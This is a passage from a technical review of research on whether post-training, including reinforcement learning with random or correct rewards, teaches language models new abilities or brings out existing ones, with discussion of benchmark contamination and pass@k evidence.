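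One problem was to find the total cost of some pastries. The model with the new output layer set out the steps properly and found the three subtotals, but added $204, $160 and $330 to get $894. The chat version wrote $694, which is correct. Given the chat version's text up to that digit, the base model would also have written an 8. Lin and colleagues would count this as one changed token among many unchanged ones, but the answer depends on it.

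Chen and colleagues conclude that alignment also involves deeper knowledge, particularly for reasoning. Their result shows that the gain in mathematics is more than a change of wording, but it doesn't show that the base model lacked the skill, because the inner layers can contain an ability that the output layer alone can't bring out.

### Measuring a task by its shortest program

This disagreement is partly about words, since "knowledge" and "superficial" have no agreed definitions and each side can choose ones that suit its results. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) proposes instead to measure how much one has to add to a model to reach a given score.

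A task *T*, in their definition, consists of a set of possible inputs and outputs, a probability for each input and a rule for scoring answers. The complexity of the task at score δ is the length, in bits, of the shortest program *P* that scores at least δ on average. If the program can also use a model with weights θ, the definition becomes

C(T_δ | θ) = min { length of P : score of P with access to θ ≥ δ }.

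A program that solves 90% of grade-school word problems without using a model would presumably be very long, since it would have to handle ordinary English as well as arithmetic. If it can use a good model, it may need only a few lines to load the model and tell it what to do. The hypothesis is then that a pre-trained model lets a short program reach a high score on many complex tasks of practical interest.

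Nobody can compute the shortest program in general, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues built many programs and measured them. This lets them compare the three kinds of support for the hypothesis on one scale.

For training examples, the program contains them in compressed form, unpacks them, trains the model on them and then answers the test questions. The compression uses the model's predictions. A word that the model gives probability *p* takes −log₂ *p* bits, so a word with probability one half takes 1 bit and a word with probability 1 in 1,000 takes about 10 bits. The total is the same as the loss, except that it uses base-2 logarithms and is summed instead of averaged. Examples that the model already predicts well therefore add very little to the program's length.

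For adapters, the program contains the trained weights, normally at 16 bits each. A variant learns how many weights to keep and how precisely to store them. For prompts, the program contains the prompt, compressed the same way as the training examples. In each case, the length also includes the script that runs everything, but not standard software libraries or the model itself.

The experiments used three open models, SmolLM3 with 3 billion weights and two sizes of Olmo3 with 7 and 32 billion. Most of the experiments started from checkpoints at the end of the first stage of pre-training. The tasks were GSM8K, translation from English to French, and IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys simple rules such as "do not use commas". The table gives some results for these checkpoints.

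| Model and task | Program length | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo3 32B, mathematics | 4,358 bits (0.5 kilobytes) | 72.2% |
| Olmo3 32B, mathematics | 1.2 million bits (151 kilobytes) | 78.4% |
| Olmo3 7B, mathematics | 5 million bits (0.6 megabytes) | 67.6%, its best |
| Olmo3 7B, rule-following | 25 million bits (3 megabytes) | 68.5%, its best |
| SmolLM3 3B, mathematics | 50 billion bits (6.2 gigabytes) | 58.4%, its best |

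Without help, none of the three models solved more than 29.6% of the mathematics problems. Most of the shortest programs were prompts, for which the script alone takes 3,704 bits. If the 4,358-bit program was one of these, the prompt had only 654 bits, or 82 bytes. In translation, a 3,992-bit program similarly raised the 7-billion-weight Olmo3 from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches a reference.

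As a control, the experimenters used the same methods on models with random weights. Without pre-training, Olmo3 7B scored at most 1.1% in mathematics, compared with 67.6% after pre-training, so the added material alone was almost useless for mathematics. The untrained model reached 26.6% in rule-following, probably because a model can follow some rules, such as avoiding commas, by accident.

Including the score δ in the definition also settles some of the dispute with the critics. Olmo3 32B reaches 72.2% with about 4,000 bits, but the next 6 points take roughly 275 times as many. Raghavendra and colleagues can therefore be right that scores keep rising with more data, even though most of the final score takes very few bits to reach. Chen and colleagues' method of training only the output layer, when applied to Olmo3 7B, produced programs that were longer and less accurate than others. This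 suggests that training the output layer is a poor way to get gains with few bits, and that 58% may understate how much of the gain in mathematics is easy to bring out.

### The effect of post-training

Vergara-Browne and colleagues also compared the pre-trained checkpoints with the finished models, which had gone through post-training, the full series of fine-tuning stages that a developer uses to make an assistant. SmolLM3's best score rose from 58.4% to 82.8% in mathematics and from 49.6% to 70.5% in rule-following. Beyond about 10,000 bits, longer programs hardly improved the finished models' scores, whereas the pre-trained models had needed megabytes or gigabytes to reach their best scores.

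They interpret this as post-training making accessible what the model had already learned. But C(T_δ | θ) would also fall if post-training had added new content to the weights, because the program would no longer need to supply it. The higher scores after post-training are consistent with that. None of the programs they tried got the pre-trained SmolLM3 above 58.4% in mathematics, so the comparison gives no evidence that the ability to score the other 24 points was already in the model.

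The post-training data also included training material for both GSM8K and IFEval, which Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge could explain part of the effect. If the comparison started from the same early checkpoints as most of their experiments, it also includes the effect of another 3.2 trillion tokens of general training, which SmolLM3 went through between its first stage and its post-training.

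### What a short program leaves open

Every length in these results is an upper bound, since somebody may yet find a shorter program. Some of the bounds are probably very loose. The 6.2-gigabyte program for SmolLM3 is about the size of the model itself, which has 3 billion weights at 16 bits each, so it evidently stores a complete fine-tuned copy. The mathematics training set takes up only about 30 million bits, or 4 megabytes. A program that stored this data and repeated the same training run should produce the same copy and score at less than a thousandth of the length. The shorter program didn't do as well in the experiments, perhaps because they used different learning rates for the two methods.

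There is also no agreed length at which a change stops being superficial. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reasonably report the whole curve of length against score instead of choosing a cutoff, but this leaves the restated hypothesis with no clear point at which it would be false. Someone who thinks a megabyte is tiny next to the terabytes of pre-training data will read the curve as support for the hypothesis, while someone else will read the same curve as showing a lot of new information.

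The larger problem for separating reuse from uptake is that a new fact can take very few bits to store. Suppose each answer about the 100 news events in Raghavendra and colleagues' experiment is one of a million equally likely names. Each answer would take about 20 bits, because 2²⁰ is about a million, and all 100 would take about 2,000. Matching the answers to their questions would add some more, but the total could still be smaller than the script that runs a prompt. A program of that size could raise the score on the direct questions from 8% to nearly 100%, and almost all of the gain would be uptake.

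The mathematics result is more convincing because GSM8K has over a thousand test problems. A 654-bit prompt holds less than one bit per problem, so it can't contain the answers, and the model must have worked them out.

Even this argument has a gap, because a new rule can be as short as a new fact and still apply to any number of questions. Suppose a prompt defines an invented operation, a ★ b = 2a + b. The definition takes perhaps a few dozen bits, but it could take a model that had never seen it from almost no correct answers to almost all correct on thousands of problems. The model would use arithmetic from pre-training, but without the definition there would be no gain. The argument holds for grade-school mathematics only because the rules are all over the web, so the base model has certainly seen them.

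Donoway and colleagues count bits in another way, using excess description length, which measures the information a model absorbs from its training data. This does not by itself remove the difficulty, because a new rule and an instruction to use an old one can be equally short. It helps to know what the added bits contain. Anyone can read a prompt and check whether it states a new rule, but checking a set of adapter weights is much harder.

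## Mathematics gains from random rewards

Experimenters can rarely tell from a trained model's weights whether training added a new rule or only made an old one easier to use. They can instead limit the information that training provides. In reinforcement learning on mathematics, they can give rewards at random instead of for correct answers. If the score still rises, the gain can't come from information in the rewards about which answers were right.

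The ordinary method, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, has four steps.

1. The model writes several answers to the same question, often between 4 and 16.
2. A program compares each final result with the known answer, and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.
3. The program subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Rewards of 1, 0, 1 and 0 become +1, −1, +1 and −1. If all the rewards are equal, they all become zero and the model learns nothing from that question.
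4. Training raises the probability of every word in the answers with positive numbers, and lowers it in the answers with negative ones.

The model sees no worked solutions except its own. With a coin toss in step 2, training is as likely to raise an answer's probability as to lower it, so the changes should cancel on average. This holds even if most of the rewarded answers are correct, because most of the penalised ones will be correct too.

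### Gains on Qwen but not on Llama or OLMo

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, with several kinds of reward. They tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems in subjects such as algebra and number theory. Before this training, the model scored 49.4%.

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
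| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| The correct answer, with only one training question | 26.0 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a marked box | 13.8 |

Rewarding 0.1%, 30% or 70% of answers at random, instead of 50%, also raised the score, though at different speeds. Only the random rewards carry no information about the answers. Rewarding a wrong answer may still reinforce something useful, because the answer can follow from mostly sound reasoning.

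The same training mostly failed on other model families. With random rewards, Llama and OLMo models stayed about the same or got worse, and the OLMo models clearly improved only with correct rewards. Random rewards therefore don't generally improve models' mathematics, and the gain must depend on something Qwen had before this training.

Part of the gain comes from the model's habit of writing Python. Before this training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B used Python in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code and had to predict the output. It got 60.9% of those answers right, compared with 28.0% of its answers in ordinary language. Under random rewards, the share of answers with code rose as high as 95.6%. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, this shift alone would have added about 10 points, roughly half of the gain.

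Writing code in answers only helps a model that is good at it. A fine-tuned version of OLMo 2 wrote code in 98% of its answers and got 21% of those answers right, compared with 40% of its answers in ordinary language. The Llama models that Shao and colleagues examined wrote no code.

Prompts are a direct control here too. Forcing Qwen2.5-Math-7B to begin its answers with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15.0 points, but lowered the score of an 8-billion-weight Llama by 21.6. A follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, reports that an irrelevant prompt added 19.4 points to the Qwen model's score. These gains probably overlap, so they can't simply be subtracted from the 21.4. But prompting produced most of a gain that size without any training, which is strong evidence of reuse.

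Code explains only part of the gains. When Shao and colleagues rewarded boxed answers only if they contained no Python, the gain from the format reward disappeared. With the same restriction, rewarding wrong answers still worked as well as before on MATH-500, but less well on harder tests. They suggest that training also brought out other useful habits, such as repeating less.

### How clipping could turn noise into a gain

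If the updates from random rewards cancel out, something else must make the model write more code. Shao and colleagues proposed that the cause is clipping, a safeguard that limits how far training moves a model from the version that wrote the answers. Training needs this safeguard because it makes several small updates from each batch of answers.

After each update, the training program calculates a ratio for every word:

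*R* = (probability under the current model) / (probability under the model that wrote the answer).

It then limits the incentive to move *R* outside a range, here 0.8 to 1.2. Above 1.2, clipping removes the upward pushes but leaves the downward ones, and below 0.8 it does the reverse. Random pushes still cancel inside the range, but outside it they tend to move *R* back toward the range.

This affects likely and unlikely words differently. A word with a probability of 0.85 has an upper limit of 0.85 × 1.2 = 1.02, which no probability can reach, so only the upward correction can ever apply to it. For a word with a probability of 0.02, the downward correction applies as soon as its probability passes 0.024. Over many updates, this would favour whatever the model already tended to write, which for Qwen includes Python.

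With clipping on, the average probability of the words in the model's answers and the share of answers with code both rose. With clipping off, neither rose in the main comparison, and the score didn't reliably improve. But when Shao and colleagues repeated the training with clipping removed from the program, results varied widely and some runs still reached high scores. Their 2025 paper treated clipping as a hypothesis, while the abstract of their 2026 revision presents it as the explanation.

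Later work suggests that claim is too strong. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that under random rewards, clipping mainly changes entropy, which is how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible words. Scores could improve whether entropy rose or fell. The paper instead emphasises how accurate the model already is. A model that is usually right produces fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded at random, so training on random rewards harms it less.

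*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested random rewards on OLMo 2. In one set of runs, no word left the clipping range, so clipping had no effect. Even so, 5 of the 15 runs that used random rewards and four answers per question gained more than 10 points. Clipping may make the gains on Qwen more reliable, but gains can occur without it.

### Did Qwen remember the test?

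In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) offer a different explanation, that Qwen had seen the test questions and answers in pre-training. To check, they gave models the first 60% of each question and counted how often a model wrote the rest word for word.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC (competition problems) | 42.2% | 0% |
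| AIME 2024 (harder competition problems) | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| MinervaMath | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the correct final answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 questions, compared with 2.4% for Llama. In one case, the general Qwen2.5-7B was given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". It completed the question, which asks when 2²⁴ is a perfect *n*th power, and solved it correctly. The model could hardly have guessed the rest of the question, so its training data must have included the question or a close copy.

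The gains from random rewards follow a similar pattern on the two AIME tests. Shao and colleagues found a 10.2-point gain on AIME 2024, but rewards other than those for correct answers changed the AIME 2025 score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. This comparison is at most suggestive, because each test has only 30 questions and AIME 2025 may be harder for the model.

Wu and colleagues also found that Qwen's starting score had been too low because the base model was tested with its official chat template, a fixed set of markers around a question and its answer. The model had not been trained with a chat template, and using this one sharply reduced its accuracy. Most of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning only restored the model's score without the template. Chandak and colleagues, whose review included *Spurious Rewards*, similarly argue that a trained model should at least beat a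 base model with a good prompt.

Wu and colleagues take the template result as a sign of recall, but it fits other kinds of reuse equally well. A poor template could suppress a memorized answer, a habit of writing code or skill in algebra, and training could restore any of them.

Their best evidence comes from new problems, which the model can't have memorised. They wrote a program that generates arithmetic expressions with random numbers and operations, such as a 5-step calculation whose answer is 8586.00036544592. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on these problems, rewarding correct answers steadily improved its performance, taking it past the estimated best the base model could reach over repeated attempts. Random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly damaged the model.

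Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination caused the gains on MATH-500. They reason that if Qwen's strength in mathematics were the cause, random rewards would also have worked on the new problems. But the new problems are long expressions with decimal answers, so they differ from MATH-500 in more than novelty. A change of strategy that helps with a geometry problem might not help with a calculation where the steps are already laid out.

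*Exploration vs Exploitation* notes that its own training questions don't appear among the listed sources of Qwen2.5-Math's training data. This doesn't settle the matter either, because the concern is mainly about the test questions.

### A memory route inside the model

If Qwen already had the answers, it's unclear why it didn't give them before the training. In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked inside the model to see whether the training had opened a route to stored answers.

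They first tracked perplexity at several points during training with rewards for wrong answers. On MATH-500, Qwen's perplexity fell on the correct answers but rose on the full text, including the question, so the model was getting better at predicting the answers and worse at predicting the text around them. Both measures rose for Llama and OLMo, and Qwen's perplexity stayed high on LiveMathBench.

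Yan and colleagues then copied the trained model's internal activity into the base model, one layer at a time, and measured how much of the accuracy gain this recovered. Copying from the feed-forward layers recovered more than copying from the attention layers. Recovery was high through layer 20 and dropped sharply at layer 21. They argue that layers 18 to 20 trigger the recall of an answer and that later layers adapt to the result. They could raise or lower the score on contaminated tests by strengthening or weakening particular neurons.

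This shows that a small part of the network affects the gain, but it is weaker evidence that the gain comes from recall. For these tests, Yan and colleagues treated a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. A question the model newly solved by writing Python would also meet that definition. Yan and colleagues also report some of the largest gains on MinervaMath, even though Wu and colleagues found that Qwen could complete only 0.4% of its questions.

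Yan and colleagues found a small gain on LiveMathBench, and answers to the same questions improved whether the rewards were correct, wrong or random. They think this may come from format or latent ability, so they don't attribute all of the gains to memory.

### Random rewards on newly generated problems

Mao and colleagues' experiments are the main evidence that random rewards can work without remembered answers. They used checkpoints of the 7-billion-weight OLMo 2 model, whose training data is public. A program generated 1,000 arithmetic word problems, such as how much change Victor gets from $84 after buying 3 pages at $8 each. The model trained on some of these and was tested on 200 others.

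They also proved what a random reward excludes. Let *R* be the reward, *C* whether the answer is correct, *X* the question and *H* everything that has happened in training so far. If the reward is an independent coin toss, then

*I*(*R*; *C* | *H*, *X*) = 0,

which means that the reward carries no information about correctness. If nothing else in training uses the answer key, someone could replace the key with a different one and the training would go exactly as before. A gain under these conditions can't be uptake from the rewards. The questions can still tell the model something, though, and Mao and colleagues point out that the complete ability need not have existed before training.

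The random-reward control is less informative when random rewards add little. At the end of OLMo 2's pre-training, correct rewards added an average of 79.5 points to a starting score of 2.5%, and random rewards added 4.3. Most of the gain therefore depended on rewarding the right answers. But the model produced those answers itself, so correct rewards may have reinforced something it could already do occasionally.

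The results changed in mid-training, a later stage that uses a smaller, selected set of texts. After the first 5 billion tokens of this stage, the model scored 13.5%, and random rewards raised that score by an average of 26.8 points. Four of the eight runs ended between 59.0% and 77.5%, and the other four between 2.5% and 17.5%.

One possible reason is that the newer checkpoint writes better answers for the random rewards to reinforce. To test this, Mao and colleagues had each checkpoint write a set of answers, then trained both checkpoints on each set with identical random rewards. They did 16 runs for every combination of checkpoint and answer set, all without clipping.

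| Answers written by | Checkpoint trained | Starting score | Average gain (points) | Best final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of pre-training | End of pre-training | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| End of pre-training | Early mid-training | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Early mid-training | End of pre-training | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Early mid-training | Early mid-training | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The mid-training checkpoint gained more on average from either set, so the quality of the answers can't be the whole explanation. But the evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. On the answers from the end of pre-training, the mid-training checkpoint gained more in only 6 of 16 matched pairs and less in 9. Only one of six comparisons planned in advance passed a correction for multiple tests, and it was about how much the score changed, whether up or down.

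The scoring program also affects these results. OLMo 2 sometimes answered a question and then invented another, and the program could take its number from the second one. When Mao and colleagues cut each output off at the next question, the pre-training checkpoint's starting score rose from 2.5% to 41.5%, while the mid-training checkpoint's rose only from 13.5% to 14.5%. By that measure, the mid-training checkpoint started well behind but then gained about 24 points on average from either set of answers, while the pre-training checkpoint got worse. The two checkpoints still respond differently to training, but their starting scores are weak evidence of which was better at arithmetic.

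### Prompts without a mathematics problem

Mao and colleagues also replaced the problems in the training prompts with random tokens. Starting from the end of mid-training, they trained one group of runs on random tokens inside the usual template, which included the instruction "Solve the math problem," and a second group on random tokens alone. Both groups received random rewards and were tested on real problems.

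| Training prompt | Average final score | Range of final scores | Runs that gained over 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random tokens with the instruction | 17.5% | 0–68.5% | 4 of 32 |
| Random tokens alone | 20.4% | 14.5–23.0% | 0 of 32 |

In the best run, the model tripled its starting score of 20.5% after training with random rewards and no mathematics problems, so it can't have learned new mathematics from its training data. The instruction presumably led it to write something like a solution, and the random rewards then happened to reinforce a useful way of writing one.

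But the average score with the instruction was slightly lower than the starting score, and eight runs fell to 5% or less. The solid result is that the instruction made training change the model more. Half of the runs with it moved up or down by more than 10 points, and none did without it. The difference in large gains, 4 with the instruction and 0 without, could easily be chance. The two sets of random tokens also came from slightly different vocabularies, so the instruction wasn't the only thing that changed.

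### What the disagreement turns on

Wu and colleagues found no reliable gain from random rewards on new problems, while Mao and colleagues found some large gains. The results conflict partly because of the practice of reporting the best runs. When the best of eight runs was taken at each of the 12 mid-training checkpoints, average accuracy rose from 18.5% to 56.0%. Across all 96 runs, it rose only 3.7 points, to 22.2%, and at four checkpoints the average fell. Many of these runs would fit Wu and colleagues' description of unstable training without reliable improvement.

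The best run shows that training on random rewards can sometimes lead to a high score, but it is a poor guide to the next run. The best of eight runs also tends to score higher than the best of four, even if nothing else differs. Choosing the best run reintroduces the answer key, because all the runs have to be scored against it. The choice among eight runs provides at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information, but that can be enough to separate a very good model from a useless one.

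The problems also differed. Wu and colleagues used long, bare calculations, whereas Mao and colleagues used short word problems like those in OLMo 2's mid-training data, which included the GSM8K training questions and other material in the same style. New numbers and names prevent the model from recalling a particular answer, but it can still use a familiar method.

These experiments rule out the general claim that random rewards only bring back memorised answers. Memory may still have mattered for Qwen on MATH-500, where the evidence of contamination is strong. The gain there seems most likely to come from a mixture of remembered answers, a better template and more Python. Remembered answers and practised methods both come from earlier training, so the gain would be reuse under either explanation.

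### The same training from different starting points

Mao and colleagues use the term reachability for how far a model can improve under a given kind of training. For a starting checkpoint θ₀, a training budget *B* and a test score *J*, they define it as

Reach_B(θ₀) = sup over *A* of E[*J*(*A*_B(θ₀))],

where *A* ranges over the permitted training procedures and E is the average over the randomness of training. In words, it is the best average score that any permitted procedure can reach within the budget.

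Two checkpoints from OLMo 2's pre-training show how this can differ from the current score. Both scored 3.5% on the word problems, one after training on 462 billion tokens and the other after 839 billion. After the same training with correct rewards, the best of four runs reached 8.5% from the earlier checkpoint and 55.0% from the later one. The averages, 5.3% and 31.1%, fit the definition better. Random rewards did not improve either checkpoint's score.

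The later checkpoint did better in all four matched pairs of runs, although four pairs are too few for a conventional significance test. If the difference is real, the extra pre-training gave the model something that its answers didn't yet show but that correct rewards could build on. This could be a latent skill in arithmetic or a greater ability to learn from the rewards, and comparing checkpoints can't distinguish the two.

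*How2Everything*, the study of writing step-by-step instructions, also found that better base models were consistently better after reinforcement learning. Its test covers goals such as glazing nuts in a slow cooker. A judge model with 8 billion weights compared the instructions with a procedure from the web and checked for any failure that would keep someone from reaching the goal. For example, instructions for selling a share in a flat failed because they left out a required 30-day wait. Across three models, training with the judge's verdicts as rewards raised scores by more than 10 points.

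Models may have memorised the test procedures, which came from the kind of web pages that developers use for pre-training. To check this, the experimenters deliberately and heavily contaminated the training data of a model with 7 billion weights, but its score rose by only 3 points, so recall of the sources is unlikely to explain most of the gain.

The paper also concludes that better compliance with the format doesn't explain the gain. That is plausible, because the prompt already gives the model the goal, the materials and the number of steps. A more serious problem is that the same judge supplied the rewards in training and scored the test, and it agreed with human annotators on only 80.5% of examples. Some of the gain could come from instructions that pass the judge but wouldn't work in practice.

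## Problems solved after reinforcement learning but not before

Experiments with random rewards limit what training can add to a model. Another approach is to give the base model several attempts at each problem to see what it could already do. If a model solves a problem after reinforcement learning but not before, training may have taught it how, or the base model may have been able to solve it all along, but only rarely.

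### Pass@k

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, pass@k is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, which testers average over all the problems in a test. They don't know *p*, so they sample *n* attempts, count the *c* correct ones and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts out of *n*. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain no correct attempt.

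Suppose a model gets 2 of 64 attempts right. The estimated chance that at least one of *k* attempts is right is 1 − 62/64, or about 3%, at *k* = 1, and 1 − (48 × 47)/(64 × 63), or about 44%, at *k* = 16. Using 2/64 for *p* in the simpler formula, 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ, would give 40% at *k* = 16, but this method gives estimates that are too low on average.

Comparisons should give both models the same problems, prompts and number of attempts, as *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) does. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends reporting pass@*k* at several values of *k*, because pass@1 can rise while pass@256 falls.

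### How base models catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with models trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming problems. The trained models did better with one attempt, but when both had many attempts, the base models caught up and often solved more problems. The base models also assigned reasonable probability to the reasoning in the trained models' answers.

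If training had taught a model to solve problems the base model can't, the trained model should stay ahead however many attempts both get. Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model find its existing solutions more often. The model can also lose some rare solutions, because reinforcement learning concentrates probability on fewer ways of answering. By contrast, they found that training on a stronger model's answers can add new ways of reasoning.

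*When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) extends the comparison to 4,096 attempts at each of 3,000 problems, using a mathematics model with 1.5 billion weights. One version trained with reinforcement learning gained 23 points at one attempt. But it and three similar versions fell behind the base model at around 200 attempts, and by 4,096 they had solved 10 to 17 fewer problems. A version trained on example solutions gained 12 points at one attempt but ended up solving 24 more problems than the base model. The deficits are less than 1% of the problems, so they are better evidence that reinforcement learning's advantage disappears than that it does much damage.

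*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) examines 29 GSM8K problems that a model of the same size got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. When sampled 64 times on each problem, the base model solved all 29 at least once. Its average pass@k was 23.5% at one attempt, 60% at four and 91% at sixteen, so most of these correct answers were not rare. This is partly because the problems were chosen using a single answer to each, and a model that is often right on a problem can still get it wrong once.

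Worked examples in the prompt also raised the base model's GSM8K score from 39.6% to 74.8%, close to the 76.0% that the trained model scored without them. On the harder MATH-500 problems, the examples produced only about a third of the gain from training.

Liu and colleagues, cited in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026), disagree with the general conclusion. They argue that with long enough reinforcement learning, the trained model stays ahead even when many attempts are allowed. Du and colleagues found that longer training raised a small model's accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8% when they ignored answer format. This suggests better reasoning, but it is a one-attempt score, so it doesn't show that the model can solve problems it couldn't solve before.

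### Reweighting and accessible support

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, explain how reinforcement learning can have a large effect without adding new answers. Many versions of it maximise the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the base model. The penalty is a constant β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones. If *p*₀(*y*|*x*) is the base model's probability of giving answer *y* to question *x*, and *R* is the reward for that answer, the best possible new probabilities are

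*q*\*(*y*|*x*) ∝ *p*₀(*y*|*x*) · exp(*R*/β),

where ∝ means that the results are scaled to add up to 1. Each answer's old probability is multiplied by a factor that depends only on its reward.

If a correct answer earns a reward of 1, a wrong one earns 0, and β is 0.1, the odds of a correct answer rise by a factor of exp(10), or about 22,000. Odds of 1 to 1,000 become about 22 to 1, so a model that was almost never right becomes right 96% of the time. Odds of 1 to a billion rise only to about 1 to 45,000, and an answer with a probability of zero stays at zero.

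Real training only approximates this solution because it can reward only answers that the model samples. If the model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing an answer on each attempt, that answer will appear in eight attempts less than 1% of the time.

A language model gives almost every text some probability, so nearly any answer could in principle have come from the base model. Li and Liu therefore introduce accessible support, the set of behaviours a model can practically produce within finite budgets for sampling, search and training. They call it elicitation when training makes behaviours in this set more reliable, and creation when training adds new behaviours to it.

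Training on example answers from a stronger model can create an ability, and reinforcement learning can merely elicit one the model already has, so the type of training doesn't determine which happens. Li and Liu think that when reinforcement learning creates abilities, it usually works alongside aids such as search, tools or rewards for intermediate steps. These can help a model complete a series of unlikely steps that it would rarely complete through ordinary sampling.

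Whether reinforcement learning appears to have created an ability or elicited it depends on how many attempts the model is allowed before training. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has a 6% chance of solving it within 64 attempts and a 98% chance within 4,096. If training then made the model solve it reliably, a tester who had allowed 64 attempts would usually conclude that training created the ability, while one who had allowed 4,096 would usually conclude that training elicited it. Li and Liu accept that accessible support has no unique estimator, so a claim of creation means little unless it states the number of attempts allowed.

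### Lucky answers and limited attempts

Allowing more attempts per problem makes testers less likely to miss a real ability, but it also produces more lucky answers. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would answer about 23% of the problems correctly at least once in 256 attempts, and about 98% in 4,096.

Some of a base model's successes at large *k* are probably correct answers reached through wrong reasoning, even though base models don't guess at random. Such successes would make a base model look as capable as the trained model when it isn't. Luck is a poor explanation for the 29 GSM8K problems, though, because the base model got nearly a quarter of its first attempts right.

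Small sampling budgets cause the opposite error, because failing a problem in a few attempts is weak evidence that it is out of reach. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) gives the example of a problem that a model solves in 5% of attempts. The model is almost certain to solve it at least once in 256 attempts, but all eight attempts in a training step fail about two-thirds of the time.

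### Agents that search for information

An agent that uses tools can fail because one search depends on the result of another. For example, to find the nationality of a film's director, it must first find out who directed the film. If it can make only one search per attempt, more attempts won't help.

Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, varied both the number of attempts, *k*, and the number of rounds of interaction, *T*. Their measure, PASS@(k,T), uses the same estimator as pass@k but counts only successes within *T* rounds. They trained one copy of a 7-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning on 200 questions, and another on expert search sequences for the same questions.

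On 100 new questions like the one about the director, the model trained with reinforcement learning did slightly worse than the base model when each had one attempt per question (33.5% against 36.3%). With 64 attempts and up to five rounds, it solved 81 questions and the base model solved 77. This is the opposite of the usual pattern in mathematics, and Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning extended what the agent could do.

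The evidence for this is thin. The trained copy solved five questions that the base model didn't, and missed one that the base model solved. If each of those six questions were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would happen 22% of the time. The base model would also have about an even chance of failing all 64 attempts at a question it gets right 1% of the time.

The difference between the two training methods is less likely to be due to chance. The copy trained with reinforcement learning solved nine questions that the copy trained on expert searches didn't, and missed only one that the other copy solved. But half of that difference arose because training on expert searches made the model worse, leaving that copy with only 73 questions solved in total.

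Zhai and colleagues themselves attribute the gain to reweighting. Neither the base model nor the reinforcement learning copy benefited much from more than two rounds, and training seems to have increased the use of strategies that the base model already used sometimes. They define an agent's capability boundary as the problems it could solve with unlimited attempts. Taken literally, this definition leaves hardly any room for training to expand the boundary, because a model gives almost every answer some probability.

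### Training on problems that the model never solves

Ordinary reinforcement learning can't use a problem if every attempt fails, so problems slightly too hard for the model contribute almost nothing. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) tried to get around this in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* with three rounds of training, each with three steps.

1. The model makes up to 256 attempts at each training problem, which identifies those it solves rarely or never.
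2. It trains on solutions from a teacher to 20 of these problems.
3. It goes through reinforcement learning on problems of suitable difficulty, including some that it could not solve before.

Across five models, average pass@256 on three mathematics tests rose by 9.8 points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. The base models left a total of 538 problems unsolved after 256 attempts at each. The newly trained models solved 226 of these but failed on 38 problems that their base models had solved.

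This is better evidence of expansion than the agent study, but the rewards may not have caused the gain. The sixty or so teacher solutions can't cover the test problems, but they can teach the model habits such as checking a result or trying a second approach. The main comparison doesn't include a model trained only on the teacher's solutions, so we can't distinguish their effect from that of the reinforcement learning.

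Some of the starting scores also look too low. Qwen3-8B solved only 20.3% of MATH-500 in one attempt, but *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports 76.0% for the base version of the same model. If a length limit or an unreadable answer format lowered the starting score, some of the gain may come from fixing that problem.

### Which decisions training changes

Zhang, Lu and colleagues also looked for the individual word choices that produced a gain. Reinforcement learning had raised the one-attempt score of a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights from 10.0% to 19.3% on 120 AIME problems. They built a hybrid that compares the two models' most likely next words at every step. It uses the trained model's word if they differ and samples from the base model if they match. The hybrid took only about 4% of its words from the trained model but scored 18.4%, recovering 90.5%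 of the gain.

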